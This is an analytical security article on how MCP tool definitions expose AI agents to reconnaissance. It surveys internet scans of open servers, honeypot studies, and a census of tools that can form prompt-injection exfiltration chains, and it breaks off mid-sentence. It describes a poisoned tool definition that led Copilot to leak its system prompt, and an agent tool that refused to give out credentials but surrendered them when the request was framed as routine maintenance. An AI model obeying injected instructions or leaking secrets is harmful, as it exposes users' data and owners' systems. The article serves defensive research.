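# Tool Descriptions as a Source of Information for Attackers on AI Agents

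## What agents publish about their tools and what it reveals

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, together with the program that runs it. A tool may look up the weather, query a customer database or send an email. The available tools vary by company, so someone has to give the model a written description of each one. This description, called a *tool definition*, contains the tool's name, a prose explanation of its purpose, a machine-readable *input schema* that specifies its inputs, and a few optional fields. A *tool list* is the set of definitions that a server returns when a client requests them.

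Tool lists usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An attacker who reads one learns what the system behind it can do. It is still unclear how much that helps the attacker, and what a server's owner gains or loses by publishing less.

### How an agent learns of its tools

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and any number of servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor, and it passes their requests to the language model. Servers are programs that offer tools, and each may run on the user's machine or on one belonging to a company or a stranger. Inside the host, a client handles the traffic with a server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), one host can run several clients, and every request is self-contained, carrying its own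 protocol version and capabilities.

Until the Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, client and server opened with a handshake and then held a session. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the maintainers removed both. In an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that houses the protocol, a developer described the revision as a break with the earlier standard, mainly for deployments that spread over many server machines. The revision changes little about who can read a tool list, because the old handshake settled versions and capabilities but did not check identity. A stranger who reaches a server that demands no credentials can now read the list with one request, without first completing an opening exchange.

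*MCP Tools*, an article by Beretta, Carlock and Pease from the software company Elastic, illustrates the sequence with a user who wants a summary of the security alerts on one computer. The client first asks the server for its tool list. When the user types the request, the client sends it to the model along with the names, descriptions and parameters of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call containing the name of the alert-fetching tool and the computer's name as its input. Some clients then ask the user for approval. The client forwards the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result, and the model turns the result into an answer. The model never sees the tool's code during this sequence, so it has to rely on the definition.

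Under the specification's page on the subject, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, a server that offers tools must answer the list request (`tools/list`) with the tools currently available to the client that asks. The set may be empty, may change over time and may depend on the caller's permissions. A definition can hold seven fields:

- **Name:** an identifier, which should be unique within the server and at most 128 characters long.
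- **Title:** an optional, more readable name for display.
- **Description:** free text on what the tool does.
- **Icons:** optional pictures for the user interface.
- **Input schema:** the inputs, with their types, which of them the caller must supply, and usually a short description of each.
- **Output schema:** optionally, the form of the result.
- **Annotations:** optional hints about the tool's behaviour, which clients must distrust unless they trust the server.

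Even a short definition can reveal details of the owner's system. One sample on the same page is a tool named `execute_sql`, with the description "Execute SQL on Google Cloud Spanner" and two inputs, a region and a query. A reader learns which database product the owner uses and that the tool accepts whole queries as text.

Developers also don't have to write tool definitions deliberately. Beretta and colleagues build their examples with FastMCP, an open-source Python framework that uses a function's name as the tool's name and the explanatory comment inside the function as the description, and generates the input schema from the function's parameters. A programmer's note meant for colleagues can therefore end up in the tool list without anyone deciding to publish it.

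### Two readers and two dangers

The model reads each tool definition to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. Anyone else who can reach the server can read it too, and some servers on the open internet respond to anyone. The agent's user often does not see the definition because, as Beretta and colleagues point out, host programs often hide tool metadata by default.

Three terms distinguish the resulting dangers. *Reconnaissance* means gathering information about a target before attacking it. *Prompt injection* means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. *Tool poisoning* is prompt injection through a tool definition.

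In reconnaissance, an attacker reads accurate tool definitions to learn about a server, and the likely victim is the server's owner. The more accurate the definitions are, the more they reveal. In tool poisoning, the attacker writes a definition for someone else's model to read, and the victim is the person who connected that model to the attacker's server. The two attacks require mostly different defences. Scanning definitions for hidden instructions does not stop a stranger from reading accurate ones. A user who chose to connect to a poisoned server, believing it was harmless, is not protected by closing the tool list to strangers.

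A poisoned tool definition can also collect information about tools that the attacker's own server does not offer. Beretta and colleagues wrote one for a code-formatting tool and ran it against GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The model filled one of the tool's inputs with part of its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer), details of the user's machine, and a list of its other available tools.

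### The threat that MCP-34 names

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, March 2026) sorts the threats to MCP systems into 38 numbered categories. At least five of these concern tool names or definitions that deceive the model. A separate category, MCP-34, "Tool Manifest Reconnaissance", covers what attackers can learn from accurate definitions ("manifest" is the taxonomy's word for what a server publishes about its tools). Shen, Toyoda and Leung argue that an attacker has to scan older systems to find out what they can do, while an MCP server gives a detailed map of its capabilities to any client that connects.

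Shen and colleagues list five kinds of leak. Input schemas can show what data a server expects and which internal systems it connects to. Descriptions can contain the names of those systems or details of how the tool works. Tool names alone can reveal which operations are possible, such as deleting a database. Example values, which developers add to help the model fill in an input, may be real and sensitive. Version details can reveal an outdated component with known flaws.

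Shen and colleagues illustrate this with three scenarios. In the first, an attacker connects to an internal server and finds tools for deleting users and granting administrator rights. In the second, the sample value in a file-reading tool shows that the tool can open the operating system's own files. In the third, a tool description contains the internal address of a customer database. Shen and colleagues give no victim, date or source for these scenarios, so they are best read as thought experiments. The first also assumes a lot, because its attacker can already reach an internal server.

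The entry ends with five mitigations:

1. Require authentication before serving the list.
2. Remove sensitive details, example values among them.
3. Publish only the minimum that tool selection requires.
4. Log every request for the list and watch for unusual patterns.
5. Serve different lists to different clients, according to their identity.

Authentication and identity-dependent lists limit who can read the tool descriptions. Redaction and minimal wording shorten the text without changing who can read it. Logging hides nothing, but it is the only one of the five measures that would produce evidence on whether attackers read tool lists in practice. Shen and colleagues do not report testing any of them.

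Evidence is the weak point of the entry. Shen and colleagues state a strict rule: they kept a candidate threat only if documented evidence existed that somebody had carried it out, in a laboratory or in production, and they removed every candidate without such a match. They then name four bodies of evidence and what each one supports:

| Evidence | Threats it supports, according to Shen and colleagues |
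|---|---|
| A public vulnerability record for a widely used client package | Command injection, sandbox escape |
| An advisory on the theft of private GitHub data through an agent | Chained tools, indirect prompt injection, data exfiltration |
| Research demonstrations, including a set of 31 attacks | Credential theft, cross-tool injection, tool poisoning, preference manipulation, name collision |
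| Community reports from two public registries of MCP servers | Manipulated definitions, squatting on tool names |

Reconnaissance through tool lists appears in none of the rows. The MCP-34 entry cites two works, but neither covers it. The first is a 2023 list of the top ten API security risks from OWASP, a web-security foundation, and it predates MCP. The second is the code repository of MCP-Scan, a scanner that looks for poisoning, meaning malicious instructions in tool definitions. Shen and colleagues compare five security products, including MCP-Scan, against their own taxonomy and credit none of them with covering MCP-34.

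Shen and colleagues' classification of the entry is also not entirely consistent. They class it as information disclosure under STRIDE, an older scheme that sorts threats into six categories. But when they map it to OWASP's lists for language models and agents, they put it with supply-chain vulnerabilities, beside tampered software packages, and leave it out of the row for sensitive information disclosure.

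The remaining argument rests on the protocol's design. A server that gives its tool list to anyone who asks will also give it to attackers, and no experiment is needed to show this. However, the entry offers no evidence that attackers who have read the list do better than those who have not.

### The technique in MITRE's catalogue

There is somewhat better evidence for a different way of getting the information. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists discovering tool definitions as AML.T0084.001, "Tool Definitions", under the broader technique "Discover AI Agent Configuration". MITRE added the entry in September 2025, according to its *Updates* (2025), as part of a group of agent techniques it had developed with the security company Zenity. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques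 in that first group.

According to MITRE's *Tool Definitions*, an attacker who knows an agent's tools can tell which actions the agent can take, which document stores it can reach, and whether it has a way to send data out, such as email. The attacker can then pick the agents most worth attacking. In MCP-34, Shen and colleagues describe an attacker mapping a single server, whereas MITRE's entry also covers choosing among many targets.

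In its data for July 2026, MITRE rated the technique "Demonstrated", which means that it was effective in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or in a demonstration on a realistic system. This is the middle of three grades. The lower grade, "Feasible", means that a technique has worked in research, and the higher grade, "Realized", means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

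One of the linked case studies helps explain the rating. Researchers wrote to a support inbox that an AI agent answered. When the agent replied to an address they had chosen, they inferred that it had a tool for sending email. Further messages revealed that it could also fetch customer records from Salesforce, a sales database. The researchers combined the two tools to extract the records. The attack depended on knowing about both tools, but the researchers learned about them by observing and questioning the agent, not from a server's tool list, so keeping such a list private would not have stopped them.

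MITRE's ATLAS catalogue puts "Tool Definitions" under "Discovery", which covers learning one's way around a system, often after breaking in. Reconnaissance, which covers gathering information to plan future operations, is a separate heading. The routes listed for the broader technique are configuration dashboards, configuration files and questions to the agent. They do not include a public server's response to a request to list its tools, which would fit more naturally under reconnaissance when an outsider reads it. Tool poisoning has its own entry, with a sub-entry for poisoned definitions, so ATLAS distinguishes attackers who read tool definitions from those who write poisoned ones.

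### One definition, field by field

An invented example shows how much of a definition the model needs. Suppose that a public library lets readers renew their loans through an agent, and that its server publishes this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "renew_loan_legacy",
  "title": "Renew a loan",
  "description": "Renews a loan in ShelfTrack 4.1 on the Mill Street server. If the server is busy, writes to the nightly batch file. Use when a reader wants to keep a book longer.",
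  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "card_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Reader's card, e.g. 20417733 (front desk test card)"
      },
      "item_barcode": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Barcode on the back cover"
      },
      "waive_limit": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "description": "Staff only: ignore the three-renewal limit"
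      }
    },
    "required": ["card_number", "item_barcode"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "due_date": { "type": "string" },
      "reader_address": { "type": "string" }
    }
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
}
```

| Field | What the model needs from it | What a stranger learns |
|---|---|---|
| Name and title | A label that suggests the task | An older system is still in use |
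| Description | What the tool does and when to use it | The product, its version, the server's location, the existence of a nightly file |
| `card_number` | Which number to supply, and its format | The format, and one number that probably works |
| `item_barcode` | Where the code comes from | Very little |
| `waive_limit` | Nothing, if the caller is a reader | A staff override exists and runs through the same tool |
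| Required inputs | What it must ask the reader for | A card number and a barcode are enough; there is no PIN |
| Output schema | The reply contains the new due date | The reply also contains a home address |
| Annotations | The call changes data | The same |

A trimmed version can drop most of the right-hand column:

```json
{
  "name": "renew_loan",
  "description": "Extends the due date of a borrowed book. Use when a reader wants to keep a book longer. Fails after three renewals.",
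  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "card_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Eight digits, printed on the reader's card"
      },
      "item_barcode": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Barcode on the back cover"
      }
    },
    "required": ["card_number", "item_barcode"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "due_date": { "type": "string" } }
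  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
}
```

A model can still choose this tool and call it correctly. The sentence on when to use it is still there, a description of the format has replaced the sample card number, and the renewal limit has moved into the tool description, where it helps the model explain a refusal.

Two of the cuts do little by themselves. Deleting `waive_limit` from the definition only hides the parameter if the server still accepts it from anyone who sends it. The library should move the override into a separate tool and check that the caller is a member of staff. The existing tool should also stop returning the home address, so that the shorter output schema is accurate.

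However much the library trims the renewal tool's description, an attacker can still learn from it that a card number and a barcode are enough to renew a loan. The description has to list these inputs because the model needs them to call the tool. If the library thinks this is too lax, it has to require readers to log in.

### Older interfaces and the dispute over obscurity

Software developers published descriptions of their systems' interfaces long before MCP. An OpenAPI file lists a web service's addresses, inputs and outputs. GraphQL, a query language for web services, has a feature called introspection that lets a client request a server's complete schema. Shen and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast with traditional systems when they say an attacker has to scan them, since many of those systems would also provide this information.

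The main difference is when the legitimate reader needs the description. A programmer consults an OpenAPI file while writing a program, and the finished program usually runs without it. The owner of a private service can therefore keep the file within the company, or turn off introspection after development, and lose little. An agent's model chooses its tools while it works, from the definitions in front of it, so the owner of an MCP server cannot withdraw the list after development and can decide only who reads it and how much it contains. The model also needs to know when a tool is appropriate as well as how to call it, and statements of purpose help outsiders too.

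People have long argued over whether withholding such information counts as security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Security engineers have since applied the principle widely, usually as a warning against "security through obscurity". By this principle, a server is badly built if it is safe only while nobody knows that a certain tool exists, as in the small case of the unguarded `waive_limit`.

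Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence should not depend on keeping the system's design secret. Knowledge of the design can still help an attacker, and defenders who accept the principle still withhold details to slow attacks. MITRE recommends that organisations limit what they publish about the AI systems behind their products, because attackers use such knowledge to choose targets and tailor attacks. Some of the leaks in MCP-34 also expose information that should be secret even under Kerckhoffs's principle. A working card number in an example value is closer to a key than to a description of the system, so removing it is ordinary care with secrets.

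The *Discovery (AML.TA0008)* section of OpenClaw's published threat model covers an attacker who learns an agent's tools by asking it. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, have no specific defence against this and rate the remaining risk as low because tools are generally documented anyway, though they recommend considering controls on which tools are visible. This reasoning is convincing for a program whose code and manual are public, because the agent's answer adds almost nothing to what the attacker could look up. It applies poorly to a server that a company has written for its own use, where the tool list may be the only description of the system that an outsider ever sees.

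## Surveys of MCP servers that list their tools to anyone

Since mid-2025, security companies and academics have scanned the internet for MCP servers, and every scan has found some that list their tools to anyone. The totals range from 492 to more than 21,000. Much of this variation comes from differences in how each team searched and what it counted, so the totals are a poor guide to how fast the problem is growing.

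### Bitsight's scan of December 2025

In *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, Cruz describes how researchers at the security-ratings company Bitsight searched for MCP servers. The company already tracks hundreds of millions of web endpoints, too many to test quickly one by one, so the researchers kept only those whose hostnames or response headers suggested MCP. They tried a few conventional addresses on each and sent the opening handshake that the protocol still required at the time. When a server completed the handshake without credentials, a small program collected its tool list and other metadata.

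Roughly 1,000 servers returned their complete tool lists. One had tools for managing a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that runs packaged software), including a tool for running commands inside it. Another had tools for reading accounts and users from a customer database, and their descriptions named the product, EspoCRM. A third could send WhatsApp messages in bulk, and a fourth offered shell command execution.

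Bitsight's researchers used the tool lists to infer what an attacker could do, and Cruz doesn't report that they called any of the tools. Some of the servers were open for good reasons, such as letting agents search a product's public documentation. Cruz doesn't say how many, so the number of dangerous servers among the 1,000 is unknown.

The scan also found more than 1,100 endpoints that resembled MCP servers but all gave the same session identifier. The researchers tried to connect to a few, and none returned valid data. Cruz thinks they are honeypots, which are decoy systems that record whoever probes them. These were too crude to be counted, but the scan would have counted a honeypot with a plausible tool list as a real server.

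### The counts in order of time

Two companies had published counts five months before Bitsight. *Exposing the Unseen*, by Goldberg at the security company Knostic, reports a search using more than 100 filters on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Knostic's researchers then manually requested the tool list from each server in a sample, without calling any tools, and every server returned its list. The researchers had built their map from servers that answered a handshake without credentials, so this result does not mean every MCP server is open.

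TrendAI's *MCP Security*, from the security company Trend Micro, also appeared in July 2025. It counted only servers with neither client authentication nor encrypted traffic, which together offered 1,402 tools for systems such as databases, browser automation, finance and cloud platforms. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports that the company's total had nearly tripled by April 2026. A tool for running database queries, `execute_sql`, appeared on 70 hosts, a product that stores agents' memories on 39, and a feature for reading patients' records on at least three. These two scans are the closest to a like-for-like comparison over time, though neither report explains how TrendAI chose its targets.

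Censys, which continuously scans the whole internet, began looking for MCP servers on 24 April 2026. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Deployment can hardly have grown by two thirds in eight days, so most of the increase must come from the scanner reaching servers that were already there.

Censys also sorted the services by matching tool names against patterns. It found 1,056 with tools for querying databases directly and 687 with tools for controlling a system, such as running commands or managing processes. About 90 had a tool named something like `run_command` or `shell_exec`. One server had openly malicious tool descriptions, which Censys judged to be a constructed example of tool poisoning.

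*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., May 2026) gathered 28,715 candidates from two search engines and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid response to an MCP handshake. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found one false positive. About 41% of the 7,973 had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets users log in and grant a program limited access.

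The most recent dated count, from July 2026, is in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026). Padilla drew candidate servers from eleven sources, including software registries, MCP server directories and web certificate records, and confirmed them by handshake in four runs, three days apart.

| Date | Survey | Servers counted | Open to strangers | Did the team call tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Goldberg | 1,862 | All 119 that the team checked | No |
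| July 2025 | TrendAI | 492 | All, by definition | None reported |
| December 2025 | Cruz | About 1,000 | All, by definition | None reported |
| April 2026 | TrendAI | 1,467 | All, by definition | None reported |
| April 2026 | Censys | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool | No |
| May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 3,233 | Only in a closer look at some open servers |
| July 2026 | Padilla | 640 over four runs | 106 of the 464 in the third run | Yes, on 414 servers |

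### Why the counts differ

Some of the surveys count different things. A registry entry records that somebody has written a server, but the server may not be running. Padilla cites one analysis of 67,057 registry entries that involved no contact with live servers. The surveys in the table looked for servers that respond, but they also differ in what they count. Censys counts services, and a single address in its data hosted 177 of them. Its total also includes 319 near-copies of one deployment, which have identical tools and are each named after a different American area code.

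Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. Censys suspected the same of many servers in its own data. One of its most alarming finds, a server with what looked like a set of API keys and a name suggesting a company's production system, was probably a honeypot or an invented test.

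Servers also come and go quickly. Padilla confirmed 464 servers on 21 July, and 193 of them were gone three days later. Padilla attributes most of this to temporary deployments, such as automated test runs and developers' laptops going offline. Any single count therefore applies only to the time it was taken, and adding up several runs gives a total higher than the number of servers online at any one time.

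Padilla's third run provides the best available figure for the second half of 2026. It found 464 live servers, of which 106 (about 23%) let a caller use tools without credentials. The run was much smaller than Censys's scan, so it is weak evidence of the total number of open servers. Padilla's more prominent figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key, so this figure does not measure how many were open.

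Padilla also reports 687 tools for running shell commands without authentication. Censys had earlier reported exactly 687 *services* with system-control tools, in a much larger population. Padilla cites Censys for other data, so the match may be a copying error, though it may also be a coincidence. Leaving Padilla's figure out of estimates is safer until someone reproduces it.

### Listing tools and letting strangers call them

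A server can show its tool list to anyone but require a login to run the tools. The list still gives strangers a description of the system, which is the leak described in MCP-34. If the server also runs tools without a login, strangers can use them, and the damage depends on what the tools can access.

Most of the surveys tested only the first of these. Knostic and Censys deliberately called no tools, and neither Bitsight nor TrendAI reports any calls. Censys notes that this limits its findings, because a tool advertised as running shell commands may be a dummy or may require a separate token when called. Zhou and colleagues write that any client can call the tools of the 3,233 open servers they found, but their scan recorded how servers behaved at the handshake, which is weaker evidence than a successful call.

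On closer inspection, they did find one bad case, a customer-management server that a company had meant to run internally but had mistakenly left without authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

The cloud-security company Wiz tested both steps. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, from mid-2026, covers servers that organisations had left reachable from the internet:

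- About 70% returned their full tool list to an anonymous caller.
- About 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool.
- About 10% exposed a sensitive system behind the server.

If every server that returned data also listed its tools, then about three in five of the servers with open lists also had tools that anyone could call. The rest may have refused the call, or the tool may not have worked. Wiz does not publish the number of servers it tested, so readers cannot convert these shares into counts. To avoid doing damage, Wiz did not call tools that write or delete, so it knows those tools only from the lists.

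Wiz reached sensitive data through some of the servers. One returned a named person's retirement balance without a login. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker that held security cases and hardcoded credentials.

Wiz attributes much of this exposure to old software. It found that nearly all the exposed servers still negotiated the protocol's original version, which had no authentication mechanism. Censys found that 89% negotiated the next version, which had one. Under the old handshake, a server that supported the version a client proposed had to reply with that same version. Each figure may partly reflect the version the scanner proposed, so neither is good evidence of how old the servers are.

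### What the list adds when calls are open

A caller has to give a tool's exact name and supply its inputs in the right form, and the tool list provides the name and the input format. Wiz points out that every MCP server answers the same standard request for its tool list, so one client program can read any server's list and start calling its tools.

Calling a listed tool can also give a stranger more detail than the list contains. Wiz describes a business-analytics server with one tool that runs database queries and others that list the connected databases and their columns. A stranger who read the tool list could use the listing tools to find out what to query.

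Padilla's test program, which was run on live servers, automates the kind of target selection that MITRE describes in its catalogue. It gives each server a risk score from 0 to 100, based partly on tool names and descriptions, and uses the input schemas to pick tests. If a tool accepts a web address, for example, the program checks whether the server can be made to fetch pages from its own private network. Padilla did not run the tests without the tool lists, however, so the work does not measure how much the lists helped.

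Tool descriptions can reveal weaknesses as well as functions. In *The Other Side of the MCP Threat Conversation*, written for the internet-services company Akamai in 2026, Zavodchik, Fogel and Atias give the example of a description that warns against using a tool for administrators' records. The warning shows an attacker where the sensitive data is and suggests that the owner may be relying on the model to obey, with no check in the server's code. They offer this as analysis and present no data on attackers' behaviour.

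The tool list matters less to an attacker on some servers. Wiz found tools that were themselves AI agents with access to the machine's command line. An attacker can ask such a tool in ordinary language what it can do. One of these agents refused a direct request for credentials but supplied them when Wiz described the task as routine maintenance. If a server accepts calls without a login, hiding its list also won't stop an attacker who guesses a common tool name. Wiz therefore recommends requiring a login for calls first, even if the owner leaves the list public.

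### Do attackers read the lists?

The surveys show that strangers read tool lists. Censys's scanner requests the tools, resources and prompts of every MCP server it finds, and to a server's owner these requests look the same as an attacker's reconnaissance. The owner can therefore learn little about a visitor's intent from a log of list requests. Honeypots are more useful because their operators can watch what a visitor does after listing the tools.

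In the earliest public study, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up three kinds of decoy MCP server in autumn 2025. One was open, one required a key, and one imitated a developer's server with an exposed key. Visitors found all of them within days, but the traffic soon levelled off to the ordinary probing that any online machine receives. GreyNoise recorded no attacks specific to MCP, though its wider monitoring showed a growing number of scans for MCP servers.

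The security blog post *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (mbgsec, 2025) calls it odd that GreyNoise's results showed no internet-wide scanning by security vendors, since several had published research on MCP. GreyNoise may have counted such scans as background noise. If so, the study is still good evidence that few people were attacking MCP servers at the time, but weaker evidence that few were reading their tool lists.

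Interest had grown by the winter. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions against decoys run by the security company Pillar Security in December 2025 and January 2026. It mostly concerns criminals who resold access to other people's AI models, but the full report also mentions a separate campaign of MCP reconnaissance. The news site Techzine lists MCP servers without access controls among the misconfigurations that attackers were exploiting. Pillar calls all these sessions attacks, but reconnaissance on its own could also come from researchers or companies indexing servers.

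Santander Pelaez (2026) examined two weeks of logs from one ordinary web host in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer network that monitors attacks. Requests from 49 addresses contained a correctly formed MCP handshake. The host had no MCP server, so it is unknown whether the senders would have gone on to request a tool list. Other requests in the logs were attempts to find stored passwords and keys, which suggests that at least some of the visitors were criminals. But some of the 49 addresses may have belonged to companies like Censys, which had started its own MCP scans less than three months earlier.

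The closest thing to a case of attackers reading a tool list and then using it comes from another honeypot, which ran without authentication from May to July 2026. According to a summary on OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, a threat-intelligence site, about 1,000 sources reached the honeypot and 596 of them used MCP. Only 24 of those 596, about 4%, went on to exploit it. They ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and looked up secrets 248 times. Activity rose from 39 tool calls in May to 877 by mid-July. Someone later used three of the stolen credentials against a live Amazon cloud account.

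The summary does not specify whether these 24 sources requested the tool list first. They needed the tool names, and an attacker could guess one like `run_command`, which Censys found on 41 services. The name of a tool for looking up secrets is harder to guess, so at least some of the 24 probably read the list. The other 572 sources that used the protocol did not exploit anything, which is how a researcher or an indexing service would behave.

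Some attacks on MCP features don't depend on reading an accurate tool list. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, describes two such attacks on decoys running LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to various AI models and can connect them to MCP servers. One exploited a flaw in the login check for LiteLLM's MCP features, and the other exploited a flaw in a function for testing new server connections. In the second attack, the attackers created their own tool list and put the output of their commands into a fake tool's description to get it out of the machine.

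There is no public case of an attacker reading the tool list of a real organisation's server and then using it. This probably does happen, since the people who attacked the honeypot of summer 2026 had no obvious reason to spare real servers. Owners would have trouble noticing. Wiz explains that the server makes its usual request to the database with its usual credentials, whether the caller is a customer or an attacker, so there are no failed logins to set off an alarm. An attacker who has read the list can also call the right tool the first time, without the errors that guessing tool names would produce.

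## A census that sorted 12,230 tools by their descriptions

The scans of live servers show that strangers can collect tool definitions in bulk. A census from September 2025 tested what they could do with them. Researchers gathered the definitions of 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers, had a language model sort them by their use to an attacker, and then ran tools to see whether they worked as described. They demonstrate the attack they had in mind on a companion website, *The Demo Site of Parasites in the Toolchain*, named after the paper that reports the census.

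The attack is a prompt injection, but it differs from tool poisoning because the attacker controls none of the servers. All the tools are legitimate, and their definitions may all be accurate.

### How harmless tools combine

Suppose a user has connected an agent to a server that fetches web pages, another that reads files and a third that sends email. The user asks an ordinary question, and the agent fetches a page where an attacker has planted instructions. The model reads these along with the rest of the page. If it follows them, it uses the second server to read something private and the third to send it to the attacker.

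The researchers therefore looked for three classes of tool:

| Class | What the tools do | Examples | Why one alone is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | Bring in text that outsiders may have written | Web fetching, search, social media feeds | The attacker can mislead the model but has nothing to steal |
| Privacy access | Read the user's private data | Reading files, contacts or search history | The attacker has no way to instruct the model |
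| Network access | Send or publish text | Sending email, posting to a website | The model has nothing private to send |

A tool can belong to more than one class. For example, a tool that reads a file and uploads it belongs to both the privacy access and network access classes.

Three months before the census, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had already warned users not to combine tools that involve private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the result "a nasty security hole". The census adds an estimate of how common tools of each kind are.

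*The Demo Site of Parasites in the Toolchain* shows nine such chains in one host program and repeats one of them in two others. The stolen data included a spreadsheet, a chat history and the contents of a database, and it left through channels such as email, chat messages and shared documents. One chain used email for all three steps. The agent read a message containing the attacker's instructions, collected the user's past emails and sent them to the attacker. All the accounts belonged to the researchers. The site presents only successful runs, so it doesn't show how often the attack fails. The researchers found that some models resist it better than others.

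### From public packages to sorted tools

The researchers collected servers from two hosting platforms, PulseMCP and MCP Market, and from a public list called Awesome MCP Servers. They kept only those that a user can download and start with a single command. They then ran each server, requested its tool list, and stored the name, description and input schema of every tool. Unlike the internet scans, the census therefore covers software that anyone can download and leaves out servers that companies wrote for their own use.

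The language model received all of a server's tools at once so it could classify each one in context. For each tool, it produced a summary of the description, its reasoning and the classes it assigned. For example, a web address among a tool's inputs and a description about fetching pages would together suggest external ingestion.

People then checked the verdicts using the model's summary and reasoning, with the original description for reference, and made the final decision. This took 71 hours, or about 21 seconds per tool. The reviewers could catch obvious errors at that speed, but seeing the model's answer first makes it easier to accept a plausible mistake. A second group that labelled a sample without seeing the verdicts would give a better measure of accuracy.

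In the last stage, the researchers tested whether the tools did what their descriptions promised. A program that imitated a keyboard and mouse typed requests into a real host program, such as the code editor Cursor, and saved the resulting conversations. Each request named the tool to use. A language model read the conversations, and people checked its conclusions, which took another 143 hours. The standard varied by class:

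- An external ingestion tool passed if the outside content appeared in the conversation.
- A privacy access tool passed if it reached sensitive data, such as confidential files or message histories.
- A network access tool passed if the agent called it with private data among its inputs and it behaved like a tool for sending messages.

These tests show that a tool works when someone asks for it by name, but not that a hijacked model would find it on its own.

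The automated work took 255 hours, or less than eleven days, on one MacBook. A criminal could do the same work, and would need even fewer resources to sort the text without running the tools.

### One tool in twelve, or nearly half

The researchers found that 1,062 of the 12,230 tools (8.7%) had at least one of the three capabilities. These tools were spread over 370 servers, or 27.2% of those in the census.

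An early version of the paper reported that nearly half of all tools and about 80% of servers had a relevant capability. The revised version, from 2026, has the lower figures. Running the tools to test them probably explains much of the difference, since an accurately described tool can still fail for lack of an account or a key. The researchers may also have applied the classes more strictly. The lower figures are the better ones to use, and articles that repeat the higher ones deserve caution.

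The early version counted 602 servers with external ingestion, 521 with privacy access, 363 with network access, and 93 with all three. These counts are too high for the revised total of 370 servers, but their order is plausible because fetching information is among the most common reasons to connect an agent to other systems.

A server's purpose was a good predictor of its class. In the early count, 135 of the 152 servers for information retrieval could bring in outside text, and 42 of the 54 for communication and email could send text out. None of the 28 servers for maps and transport could send anything. An attacker who knows only that a company's agent handles email can therefore guess much of what the tool list would show.

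The servers with the most flagged tools tended to specialise. Bright Data, a service for collecting web content, had 65 tools, of which 18 were flagged, all for external ingestion. None of the top ten servers in the ranking that goes with the lower total had tools in all three classes. The full combination is therefore more likely to arise when a user connects several servers, and no single server's list would show it.

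*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) later sorted tools in much the same way, but as part of a study of flaws that let a caller's input reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without proper checks. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer each tool's main function from its description, then reviewed the categories by hand. The largest group, at 44.4%, was tools for operating a platform. Another 22.4% processed content and 14.8% gave access to the web. Tools for databases accounted for 7.1%, those for files for 6.1%, and those for running terminal commands for 5.0%.

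These shares can't be compared directly with the 8.7% in the census, because a category such as web access describes a tool's function, whether or not the tool would help to steal data. But both projects sorted large numbers of tools using published text. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* also reports that file, database and terminal access appear in many kinds of application, so a server's tool list can reveal a few sensitive tools that its category would not.

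### Sorting for attackers and for defenders

The census is good evidence that a reader can learn from a tool list which tools would be useful in an attack, since the classification needed no source code or access to a victim's system. The census is weaker evidence that the reader will be right about any particular tool. If the running tests account for most of the gap between the two versions, classifying by description alone flagged about five tools for every one that worked.

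This kind of problem affects measurements of MCP security more widely. Chen (2026) presents MCPZoo, the largest collection so far of MCP servers that researchers can run and test, and argues that most knowledge of real-world risk comes from running security scanners of unclear reliability on a small number of servers. False positives also matter less to an attacker than to a researcher, because an attacker who tries ten promising tools and finds two that work has still saved time.

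Defenders can sort tools the same way. A company could classify the tools connected to each of its agents and look for agents with tools from all three classes. It could then remove a tool, or require a person's approval before the agent sends anything out. Scanners that look for malicious servers miss this risk because they examine servers one at a time, and each server here is harmless on its own.

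A company defending its agents also has better information than someone who sorts a public registry. The registry shows which tools exist, but the company knows which ones its employees have connected to the same agent, and the danger depends on that combination. The company also has the logins needed to test whether the tools work.

The researchers recommend three defences:

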